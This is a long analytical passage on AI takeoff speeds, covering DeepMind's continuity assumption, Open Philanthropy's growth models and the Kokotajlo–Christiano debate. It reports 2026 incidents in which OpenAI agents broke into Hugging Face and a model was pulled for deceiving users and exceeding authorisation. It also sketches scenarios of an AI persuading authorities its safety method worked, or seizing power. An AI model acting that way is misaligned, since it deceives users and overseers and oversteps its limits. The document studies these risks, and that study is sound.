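Google DeepMind published the most precise statement of the premise in April 2025, in a paper on technical AGI safety by Shah and colleagues that lists "approximate continuity" among its basic assumptions. According to *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of the paper, they assume that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps if the inputs to them, computation and research effort, increase continuously.

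This version of continuity allows for a very quick takeoff. Suppose each doubling of inputs adds one unit of ability, and inputs at first double once a year. If AI then takes over much of the research and inputs double every month, AI gains twelve units in a year. Progress is still continuous relative to inputs, but developers have a month to do work for which they used to have a year. Shah and colleagues considered such an acceleration possible and thought safety work would have to speed up with it, using AI assistance. Their plan therefore depends on AI becoming useful for safety research at about the time it becomes useful for other AI research.

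Events in 2026 cast further doubt on the premise. In August, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI wanted to gather more evidence of alignment from smaller runs first. This approach applies test-and-repair during training, and it works only if alignment in the smaller runs is good evidence of alignment in the larger one.

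The following month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its leading model. The new model deceived users more often than its predecessor and was more inclined to exceed what they had authorised, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. So even a modest update can undo earlier gains in alignment. But OpenAI found the problem in internal tests and hoped to train the same base model further, which is how the process should work.

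On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that developers of aircraft and nuclear plants already use. Altman said earlier company frameworks had mainly covered the release of finished models, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. OpenAI was now writing safety cases before runs it expected to raise capability significantly.

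The proposal covers training methods, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposal does not apply to deployment inside or outside the company. Developers would also track whether models recognise tests, and set limits beyond which a run could not go ahead. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the internal checks: a colleague writes a dissenting report on each safety case, any senior leader who reviews it can veto the run, and training stops automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time.

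A safety case for a training run has to cover a model that does not exist yet, so it must draw on earlier models. OpenAI admitted that it could not make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. In effect, the company still relied on continuity but no longer assumed it would hold without evidence for each run.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained why such evidence might be hard to find. It measured how well OpenAI's models predict text they have not seen, using log-perplexity, for which lower is better. The figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. The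 recent model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki wrote that nobody could have been sure beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. He expected more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but did not know which.

Log-perplexity leaves out what models gain from later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi pointed out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A small change in log-perplexity can therefore accompany a large change in ability.

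Pachocki also thought AI might abruptly speed up research on this basic stage of training, perhaps as soon as 2027, and that safety research would probably not fully keep up. He wanted developers to agree on limits they would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed more generally that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Agreed stops would give researchers time to fix problems even if AI improved very quickly, but developers would have to set each limit before they knew which abilities lay beyond it.

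## How Open Philanthropy modelled takeoff as economic growth

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) needed a view of takeoff to decide how much of its money should go to AI rather than to farm animal welfare or preparing for pandemics. It wanted to know how large an effect AI could have and how soon. Between 2016 and 2021, its staff gradually came to treat both as questions about the growth of the world economy.

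They started with a comparison from history. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, knew that this left a lot to judgment, so he described three kinds of AI that would probably qualify:

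- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- AI that could do most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or the work that earned over half of all wages, at about the cost of human workers.
- AI that drives the transition itself, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The term "transformative AI" was meant to be broader than AGI or superintelligence, since an AI could transform the world while lacking many human abilities. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, but he was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. He relied less on surveys than on long discussions with Amodei and two other young researchers, all of them close friends, and warned that the three were not a representative sample.

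Most readers took Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI to mean a much smaller change than it intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser blamed this partly on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human power and well-being over recorded history, and they changed far more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the world wars.

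In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, replaced the comparison with a growth rate. She defined transformative AI as AI that would make the world economy grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times as fast as it was growing then. She put the chance of such AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Output growing at that rate doubles every 2.6 to 3.8 years, which is only slightly faster than the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of slow takeoff. Unlike Karnofsky's definition, hers excludes an AI that transformed warfare without raising output.

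### How growth feeds on itself

The world economy has sped up enormously before, so growth that fast may be less absurd than it sounds. A common explanation for the past acceleration is a feedback loop between ideas and people. Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) illustrates this with an invented example. Suppose that every 100 new ideas, such as better ways to farm, let the population double. A small population takes 3,000 years to think of the first 100. The larger population then takes only 1,000 years to think of the next 100, and the one after that takes 300.

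Ideas have this effect because any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a plough or a field. If a country doubles its workers and machines, it can build a copy of every factory and double its output. If its technology also becomes twice as good, output quadruples. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman illustrated the effect of repeatedly reinvesting output with an imaginary economy that starts with one unit of every input and initially produces one unit of output a year. Over each generation, every input grows by as many units as the economy was producing per year when that generation began. The table extends his example by one generation and compares it with an economy whose technology never improves.

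| Output per year | Start | After one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology never improves | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Technology grows with the other inputs | 1 | 4 | 36 | 1,764 |

In the first row output doubles every generation, which is ordinary exponential growth. In the second it grows fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold.

The loop depends on extra output producing extra people, and in the richer countries this stopped happening around 1880. Families had fewer children as they became wealthier, so new ideas raised incomes instead of population. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate of about 2% a year since about 1900.

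AI could restore the loop, because a company can buy more chips to run more copies of an AI, whereas nobody can double the number of human scientists in a year by spending more money. If AI can do the work of people, including research, more output pays for more AI workers, which produce more ideas and raise output again. Davidson thought the AI would need to be capable enough to replace people in most jobs, including cutting-edge science, starting businesses and running factories.

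### Roodman's curve

Roodman wanted to know what the shape of past growth implied about the future. He used estimates of gross world product (GWP) from 10,000 BCE to 2019, in 1990 dollars. The series begins at $1.6 billion a year, which assumes four million people each living on $400, one economist's estimate of subsistence income. It ends at $73.6 trillion. Most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so the early figures depend mainly on historians' population estimates. He did not go back further because the numbers become even more conjectural, and because before language existed, ideas may have spread no faster than people's descendants did.

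A curve on which growth speeds up as output rises fits these data very well, but it reaches infinity at a definite date. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues found the same thing in 1960 when they fitted a curve to world population and predicted, tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

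Roodman hoped that allowing for chance would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable. He built a model in which random shocks constantly push output up or down, fitted it to the data, and simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. But when he started the simulations in 2019, output still became infinite in practically all of them. The median date for this was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

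Roodman then tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and using it to predict the next figure. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though those predictions used data from the early industrial revolution. The last four figures, from 1990 onwards, were all at low percentiles. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier pattern implies.

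Roodman did not think output would become infinite, as his model projected. The model assumes that new inventions spread instantly, though in reality they take time, and it leaves out natural resources. When he added resources to a related model, the economy exploded, used them up and collapsed. He took the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable and might soar or crash, with AI the most likely cause of another explosion. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), his technical paper, presents the model as an "outside view", a historical base rate for checking more detailed forecasts. He had in mind the forecast that growth would settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, as populations stop growing and poorer countries catch up.

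The model is seriously flawed as a forecast because it assumes that output and population growth still drive each other, as they did in the past. It predicted growth of about 7% in 2020, when the recent average was about 3.5%.

### Davidson's report

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) examined whether economics gave good reason to dismiss Cotra's estimates. If growth was nearly certain to stay at about 3% a year until 2100, her estimates had to be wrong. He defined explosive growth as gross world product (GWP) growing by more than 30% a year, and asked how likely this was to happen before 2100.

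Davidson first adjusted Roodman's extrapolation. Roodman's model gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Davidson built a variant that starts from the growth rate of recent decades, which moved the median to 2082, with a range of 2035 to 2870. Giving less weight to ancient data moved it to about 2090. Uncertainty in the ancient data had little effect on Roodman's median, which moved by less than five years when he set every figure to the top or bottom of its plausible range.

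But the bad data make it harder to tell why growth sped up. Most papers describe a single change around the industrial revolution instead of a loop that gathered speed over millennia. Garfinkel thought there might have been one slow change between about 1500 and 1900. The best separate evidence for the loop comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. The more people a region had at the start, the better its technology was in 1500, with no exceptions. There are 120 ways to rank five regions, so this is unlikely to be pure luck, but Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate. Davidson thought the loop was an important part of the explanation but not all of it.

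His stronger argument does not depend on ancient history. It uses models that economists developed to explain growth since 1900, in which new ideas get harder to find. A common version is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^φ × *X*

where *A* is the level of technology, *X* is research effort, and φ measures how earlier discoveries affect later ones. One study of 80 years of American data put φ at −2.1. If that is right, researchers have to multiply about 8.6 times for each doubling of technology just to keep it improving at the same percentage rate. With 3% more researchers a year, technology improves by only about 1% a year. Since the United Nations expects population growth to slow, these models predict that economic growth will slow too. Davidson put at least 25% on a world economy that doubles only about every 50 years by 2100.

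The same models predict something very different if machines can do all the work. Output is then *AK*, where *K* is the stock of machines, including AI systems. If owners reinvest a share *s* of output and a share δ of the machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at the rate

*sA* − δ

As an invented example, let *s* be 20% and δ be 5%. The stock grows by 3% a year when *A* is 0.4 and by 30% when *A* is 1.75. Technology therefore has to improve a little more than fourfold to raise growth from 3% to 30%, and growth keeps rising for as long as technology does. Ideas are as hard to find as before, but the economy can now manufacture the researchers who find them.

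Davidson thought there was more than a 30% chance that AI able to do this would arrive in time, and more than a one in three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. Together these give a lower bound of 10% on the probability of explosive growth this century. In an overview of his appendices, he gave his own estimate as about 30%.

### The economists' objections

Most economists would have given a much lower figure. In the most thorough survey of growth forecasts Davidson could find, every expert was at least 90% sure that growth per person would average below 5% a year up to 2100, and their average forecast was 2.1%. He pointed out that few of them specialised in such long forecasts, and that the organisers had shown them data only from the twentieth century and had not asked about advanced AI or very unlikely outcomes. These are fair reasons to give the survey less weight, but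 he still did not know why experts thought explosive growth so unlikely, and listed the question for further research.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in American data on wages, productivity and investment. He found none in five of his seven tests. In the other two, he found trends towards explosive growth, but they were so slow that it would arrive around 2100 if they continued. Davidson accepted this as evidence against explosive growth before about 2040, but thought national statistics would miss the early growth of a new industry such as machine learning.

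Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed the report, gave the fullest criticism in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*. He thought growth of 30% very unlikely, and objected to the argument that because growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it might do so again. He pointed out that this ratio depends on a guess about the distant past. If ancient growth was 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% plausible. In his view, we can say with confidence only that growth has risen by about three percentage points.

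Davidson agreed that the ratio was shaky, but imagined an economist in 1600 raising the same objection. Growth had risen by only about 0.3 points by then, so the economist would have wrongly dismissed 3% growth. The reply rebuts the argument that 30% growth is impossible because nothing like it has happened, but it gives no reason to expect 30%, and Davidson did not claim that it did.

Jones also described what 30% annual growth in income per person would involve. Income would double about every two and a half years, and after 25 years people would be roughly 1,000 times richer (exact compounding gives about 700). Americans today are about 100 times richer than someone on the edge of starvation, so the gains of all human history would have to happen several times over in a generation. People would have to replace aeroplanes and airports, for example, with something much better almost as soon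 as they had built them, while the owners and pilots of the old planes lobbied against the change.

Davidson replied that large gains could come without new infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million of goods and services a year, while average output per person is about $10,000. If AI let everyone live like them, output per person would rise a hundredfold, which takes about 18 years at 30% growth. AI could also give everyone an excellent doctor, lawyer or tutor, and guide less skilled workers through practical jobs. His argument is more convincing for advice than for the other things rich people buy, since they spend a lot on things AI cannot make more of, such as houses in the best locations.

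The most important objection is that bottlenecks would limit growth. As people get better at producing something, its price falls and it becomes a smaller part of the economy. In 2018 one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, but farming has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of percent. The speed of computing has risen by more than 30% a year for decades without speeding up growth in the economy as a whole. Jones thought AI would also fail to speed up growth unless it could do everything. Self-driving cars replace drivers, for example, but adding more of them does not get anyone across town faster. Research has bottlenecks too. An AI that needs a larger particle collider to choose between its theories has to wait for people to build one.

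Davidson called the bottleneck objection partially convincing. If one essential task cannot be automated, the economy will eventually grow only as fast as that task improves, however well AI does everything else. He replied that AI might eventually automate every task, or that firms might reorganise their work to avoid the tasks it could not do. Even if some task always needed people, growth could be explosive for a while. For example, if people insist on human carers, care will eventually take up most spending, but until then the output of everything else could grow very quickly. He put the probability that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than 50%, and added that he had spent very little time on the question.

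The disagreement is mainly about how complete automation will be and how soon the remaining human tasks will hold everything else back. Growth models show why these questions matter so much, but answering them requires knowledge of what AI can do.

### The most important century

Karnofsky brought these studies together for general readers in "The Most Important Century", a series he published on his blog in the summer and autumn of 2021. He argued that this century could determine the long-term future, because AI might radically change the world within decades.

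One of the posts, "This Can't Go On", argues that growth at the present rate is temporary and must at some point speed up, slow down or end in collapse. If the economy grows by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it will be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. This is a good answer to people who consider 2% growth normal. But it only rules out such growth lasting another 8,200 years, and does not show that the change will come in this century.

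In another post, Karnofsky imagined a machine that could instantly copy people. It would restore the link between output and population, and he argued that economic growth would then explode. He used this example to introduce the AI he thought mattered most, PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"), which is close to the first kind of transformative AI on his 2016 list. He estimated that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. These forecasts cover when it will arrive but not how abrupt the change will be.

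### Why a smooth curve passes Christiano's test

The growth studies can still be compared with Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, because it uses the same quantity. Suppose world output *Y* grows at the rate

(1/*Y*) d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^*B*

where *a* and *B* are positive constants. If *B* were zero, growth would be constant. When *B* is positive, growth speeds up as output rises, and solving the equation gives

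*Y* = [*aB*(*T* − *t*)]^(−1/*B*)

where *T* is the date on which output becomes infinite. For output to double, the time left until *T* has to shrink by a factor of 2^*B*. Suppose a doubling lasts *L* years and ends *x* years before *T*. It then began *x* + *L* years before *T*, so

(*x* + *L*) / *x* = 2^*B*, which gives *x* = *L* / (2^*B* − 1)

The four-year doubling ends 4/(2^*B* − 1) years before *T*. The one-year doubling ends 1/(2^*B* − 1) years before *T*, so it starts 2^*B*/(2^*B* − 1) years before *T*. The four-year doubling therefore ends before the one-year doubling starts if 2^*B* is less than 4, which means *B* is less than 2. If *B* is exactly 2, the four-year doubling ends just as the one-year doubling starts.

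Roodman's fitted curve is far below that limit. Output on the curve is $500 trillion ten years before it becomes infinite and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. It rises about 61-fold while the remaining time shrinks tenfold, which implies a *B* of about 0.56.

| *B* | Each doubling of output multiplies growth by | Four-year doubling ends | One-year doubling starts | Takeoff by Christiano's test |
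|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 1.5 | 8.4 years before *T* | 3.1 years before *T* | Slow |
| 1 | 2 | 4 years before *T* | 2 years before *T* | Slow |
| 2 | 4 | 1.3 years before *T* | 1.3 years before *T* | Slow, but only just |
| 3 | 8 | 0.6 years before *T* | 1.1 years before *T* | Fast |

If *T* is 2047, Roodman's curve has a four-year doubling from the second half of 2034 to the second half of 2038, and its first one-year doubling begins near the end of 2043. The gap between the two is about five years, although the whole episode would still be extraordinarily quick by ordinary standards.

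A model like this cannot easily produce a fast takeoff. In Roodman's imaginary economy, output is the square of the common level of the inputs, and each input increases at a rate proportional to output, so *B* is 0.5. If output rose with the *n*th power of the inputs instead, *B* would be 1 − 1/*n*, which is always less than 1. An economy that reinvests fixed shares of its output in this way therefore always passes the test comfortably, however strong the feedback is.

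The growth equation assumes that growth speeds up gradually, so its results can't count as evidence that takeoff will be slow. In the equation, growth depends only on the current level of output, so it cannot go from 3% to 3,000% without passing through every rate in between. Roodman's random shocks make the path rougher but never make output jump. Someone who expects a sudden jump in AI capabilities will deny that the equation holds at that point. The model does not include Yudkowsky's forecast, in which the economy grows at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. The growth studies gave Open Philanthropy a reason to take very fast growth seriously and a description of how it could build up gradually. Davidson later modelled takeoff itself, measuring it by the share of human tasks AI could do instead of by output.

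The historical record offers a more independent check on continuity, because collecting it didn't require assuming a smooth curve. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020), Kokotajlo checked past growth against Christiano's test and found a second exception, besides the probable one at the start of agriculture. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. The previous doubling had taken about 6,000 years. Because the new doubling took about a sixth as long, *B* was briefly about 2.6, well above the limit.

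Both exceptions depend on very few figures. The earlier one relies on an estimate of how long output would have taken to double before 10,000 BC. Output had risen by only $0.6 billion in the previous 15,000 years and needed to rise by $1.8 billion to double, so at that pace a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. A note added in May 2020 also says that the spreadsheet behind the study was temporarily wrong, but doesn't describe the error.

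The study found no exception to Christiano's test after 3000 BC, so the industrial revolution passed. Growth during that period exceeded the predictions of Roodman's model three times in a row, but it sped up slowly enough for longer doublings to come before shorter ones. An AI takeoff could also break sharply with earlier growth and still count as slow under this test.

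## Whether economic growth is the right measure of takeoff

Christiano's test and Open Philanthropy's growth studies both look for AI's effects in world output. Kokotajlo thought this was the wrong place to look. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argued that AI could make a catastrophe unavoidable before it noticeably sped up the economy. (GDP, gross domestic product, is the total output of an economy, in this case the world's.)

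### Danger before growth

Kokotajlo based his argument on a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This point could come long before any visible takeover, for example on the day a company deploys an AI with the wrong goals, or even years earlier. More capable AI would cause both the point of no return and faster growth, but each might depend on different AI abilities and take a different amount of time to follow from them. He thought anyone who expected the two to arrive together had to explain why. He compared forecasting AI from economic output to forecasting fossil fuel use by extrapolating global temperatures.

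He listed nine ways in which the point of no return could come before AI speeds up the world economy. For example, AI can speed up the economy only by taking over many jobs, so it has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. A single brilliant AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace many workers, but it might be enough to secretly direct a political faction. Economic change can also take longer than a seizure of power. New products need factories and established firms resist them, while Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

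Kokotajlo imagined an AI whose developers had used a faulty safety method. Instead of conquering anything, it might only have to help persuade the authorities that the method had worked and that the critics were paranoid, which many respected people would probably be saying already. He also imagined rival powers keeping their best AI off the market, and persuasion tools damaging public debate so badly that people could no longer deal with the risk.

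Christiano's test misclassifies two further scenarios, in opposite directions. In one, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is bad at handling objects but good at science and at predicting people, and it soon removes its opponents. The point of no return passes with little warning. But the AI is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The takeoff therefore counts as slow under Christiano's test.

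In the other scenario, weaker AI has been making huge profits for years and everyone is alarmed, but new technology takes years to spread through the economy. Far stronger AI arrives before the earlier inventions are in wide use, and growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30%. This takeoff counts as fast, although people had years of warning.

Kokotajlo preferred to define a slow takeoff by five features of the period before the point of no return: smaller failures give people a chance to learn, the leading AIs differ from one another, many people are worried, several projects are near the front, and the world has already become strange. He admitted that this definition was imprecise, but said it described what people cared about. He thought the stock-market value of the leading AI projects was a much better measure than world output.

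### Christiano's replies

Kokotajlo's historical precedent was European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but by his reading world output did not really take off until about 1850. The main reply in the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, almost certainly by Christiano, was that growth had already sped up by 1700. The population of the United Kingdom grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76% between 1700 and 1820. Even 0.14% was high by earlier standards. At that rate, world population would have grown more than 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to 1000 AD, but the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold.

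Kokotajlo answered that his own figures for world output included several earlier centuries of similar growth, but he accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought.

He also asked Christiano how likely some of his scenarios were. Christiano gave these figures and warned that he was making them up on the spot.

| Scenario | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| Takeoff is fast by his own test | 25% |
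| AI lets a small group win in politics or war before it can speed up growth | 10% |
| The leading projects keep AI to themselves, so that growth does not speed up | 5% |
| Many people become able to make weapons of mass destruction before growth speeds up | 5% |
| At some time before growth speeds up, AI makes influential people's beliefs worse on balance | 50% |

He did not think most of these would necessarily put people past a point of no return. He also found the term unclear, because whether people can turn back depends on what they are willing to do. If they would never change course, the outcome may have been inevitable long before AI, but if they can find unprecedented political will, he thought output would probably be growing by more than 100% a year before it was too late. He did not think any reasonable definition made it very likely that the point of no return would come before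 a significant acceleration.

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano later added that AI products would take far less time to develop than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy an AI widely in the months or years before a much better one replaced it. Kokotajlo was not persuaded and still thought the point of no return would probably come first.

Christiano is right that the point of no return is hard to define. But the objection to his test does not depend on the odds Kokotajlo gives. If there is even a 10% chance that AI will become decisive in politics or war before it affects growth, ordinary growth figures are not a reliable sign of safety.

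### When steady growth fails the test

The 2023 post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raised a different difficulty, that gradual progress in AI might barely show in total output until very late. Christiano answered with a simple model in which AI and people do the same work, so that total output is the sum of what each produces. Suppose people always produce 100 units a year and AI output, *A*, multiplies by *g* every year. Total output doubles in the next year if

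100 + *gA* = 2(100 + *A*), which gives *A* = 100 / (*g* − 2)

The table applies this to several growth rates.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output over the previous four years | Takeoff by Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200 | 2.9-fold | Slow |
| 3 | 100 | Just under twofold | Borderline |
| 4 | 50 | 1.5-fold | Fast |
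| 10 | 12.5 | 1.1-fold | Fast |

In the second row, a little growth in what people produce is enough to make takeoff slow. Christiano thought the output of general AI was already growing more than threefold a year, which by itself would make takeoff fast. But he expected AI and people to make each other more productive, as they do today, so AI would raise total output well before it could replace anyone. In one version of this, AI can do short tasks long before it can do long ones, and he put perhaps 30% on that being enough to make takeoff clearly slow.

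He also raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% when he wrote his 2018 essay to 40–50%. Nearly all of that probability was for takeoffs close to the border between fast and slow. His probability of something like a sudden jump had kept falling and was below 10%. So the best-known advocate of slow takeoff had become less confident that takeoff would be slow by his own definition, but more confident that progress would be continuous.

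### Counting what AI earns

Christiano also proposed a measure that could give evidence sooner: how much general AI systems are earning just before growth becomes explosive. On the slow-takeoff view, they will be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by then. On the fast-takeoff view, they will be earning less, and Christiano suggested a range from $10 million to $10 trillion.

The range covers six tenfold steps. If explosive growth is equally likely to begin during any of them, each step that passes without it rules out a sixth of the fast-takeoff possibilities. Christiano guessed that revenue in 2023 would be about $1 billion, two steps above the bottom of the range. Reaching that level without explosive growth would multiply the odds in favor of slow takeoff by 1 / (1 − 2/6), or 1.5. At $100 billion, the factor would be 3.

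A researcher who expected a fast takeoff objected that his view implied no prediction about this revenue. He did not regard language models as early versions of AGI, so he could not predict their earnings from his belief about AGI, just as a physicist cannot work out the half-life of tritium from the conservation of energy. He also argued that almost everyone must have expected AI to earn $1 billion eventually, since translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry.

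Christiano replied that people who believed in fast takeoff had to expect that AI would not transform the world before AGI, and asked where they thought its revenue would level off. His argument gets stronger as revenue approaches trillions of dollars. But the early odds depend heavily on where the range of possible plateaus starts. If it had started at $1 billion, revenue in 2023 would have been no evidence.

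The odds also depend on which revenue counts. Christiano's $1 billion covered only large, general deep-learning systems. Davidson noted in 2023 that estimates of the whole AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, though he did not know how reliable they were. On those figures the factor would already have been between 2 and 3.

Even revenue of $100 billion a year from general systems alone would be only modest evidence. If the range extends to $100 trillion, as Christiano suggested to be more generous to the other side, the factor at $100 billion falls from 3 to about 2.3. Revenue would still have to grow 100-fold to reach $10 trillion. That would take a little over four years if revenue tripled every year, and Christiano's view predicts more than that before growth becomes explosive.

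### Davidson's measure

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson cited Kokotajlo and agreed with him that economic data might reveal dangerous abilities only long after they had appeared. He therefore separated takeoff in AI's capabilities from takeoff in its impact, and concentrated on capabilities. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them.

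Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020. AI can readily automate a task if firms would profit from using it, could make the necessary changes within a year, and have enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. This includes tasks that firms have not yet automated. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it goes to workers. At the 20% mark, AI could add about a fifth of that half, or $10 trillion a year, to world output.

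Davidson released a draft of *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* in January 2023, and Open Philanthropy put the report on its website that June. He calculates how long takeoff would last much as one would for a journey, by dividing distance by speed.

The distance is the extra "effective compute" that developers need to go from 20% automation to full automation. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. It doubles if better algorithms get the same result with half the computation. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. The evidence for these figures is thin. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2, and he guessed that covering the distance might take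 two more improvements of that size, or a factor of about 100,000. Differences in human brain size and IQ suggested a factor nearer 100.

The speed depends on three quantities:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

In a simple version of the model, people do all the research and effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. In a more careful version, which includes more of the things that slow research down, the same increase takes about twelve.

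AI speeds up its own development by helping with the research. If AI does a share *x* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies the work done by at least 1/(1 − *x*). A very large number of AI workers can raise this multiplier to at most 1/(1 − *x*)³, given Davidson's guess about how much the remaining human tasks limit the total. The multiplier is therefore between 1.25 and about 2 when AI does 20% of the tasks, and between 4 and 64 when it does 75%. Faster research leads to better algorithms and chips, and so to AI that can do more of the research. AI also raises economic output, which helps to pay for larger training runs.

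With this feedback, Davidson's best guesses gave a takeoff of about five years. He then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen values for his assumptions, and the median takeoff was about three years. The table gives the results in years.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations, all cognitive tasks | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulations in which AGI needs much less computation | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
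| Davidson's own judgement, all cognitive tasks | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Davidson's own judgement, only tasks in AI and chip research | 1 | 5 | 25 |

After full automation, he expected AI far beyond human ability in less than a year unless people deliberately slowed down.

### What moves the three-year figure

The most important assumption is how much computation AGI would need. Davidson's median was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, when the largest training run so far had used about 3 × 10^24. Lowering that median to about 10^31, as in the second row of the table, shortens takeoff to 1.7 years. One reason is that the distance from 20% to 100% cannot be greater than the distance from today's AI to AGI. Another is that if AGI is easy to build, developers will still be using only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so they can speed up quickly by using more.

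The size of the gap is the second most important factor, followed by the efficiency lost when many researchers work at once and the improvement in algorithms from each increase in research. These factors matter so much because the number of AI researchers in the model soon becomes enormous.

Some of the model's results come from less visible choices in its code. One critic found that the code ties the difficulty of the easiest tasks to the gap between the requirements for 20% and full automation. If a user raises the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 operations but leaves the requirement for 20% automation at 10^32, the model makes the first 5% of tasks about twelve times easier to automate and brings forward the surge in AI investment by about two and a half years. It is hard to see why making the hardest tasks harder should make the easiest ones easier. This is a reason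 to treat the three-year estimate as rough, though it doesn't refute it.

The model also assumes that AI improves continuously as effective compute grows, so it cannot test whether Yudkowsky was right to expect a jump. Davidson accounted for jumps separately, tentatively putting about 6% on one near the human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The possibility of jumps was the main reason his probability of a takeoff in under a year was about ten percentage points higher than in the simulations. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a shorter essay about the research, he wrote that even without jumps he would give a takeoff of under a year about a 15% chance.

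### What the funder's staff believed by the end of 2022

Davidson's report appeared in January 2023, but it is so large that most of the work must have been done in 2022. It gives his own views rather than the funder's official position, though Karnofsky, Cotra and Christiano all commented on it. Davidson, one of the funder's main researchers on the subject, by then expected continuous progress compressed into a few years. He described this as a reply to Christiano, agreeing that takeoff would probably be continuous but adding that it might still be very fast. He gave about a 50% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them in less than three years, and about a 25% chance that this would take less than one year.

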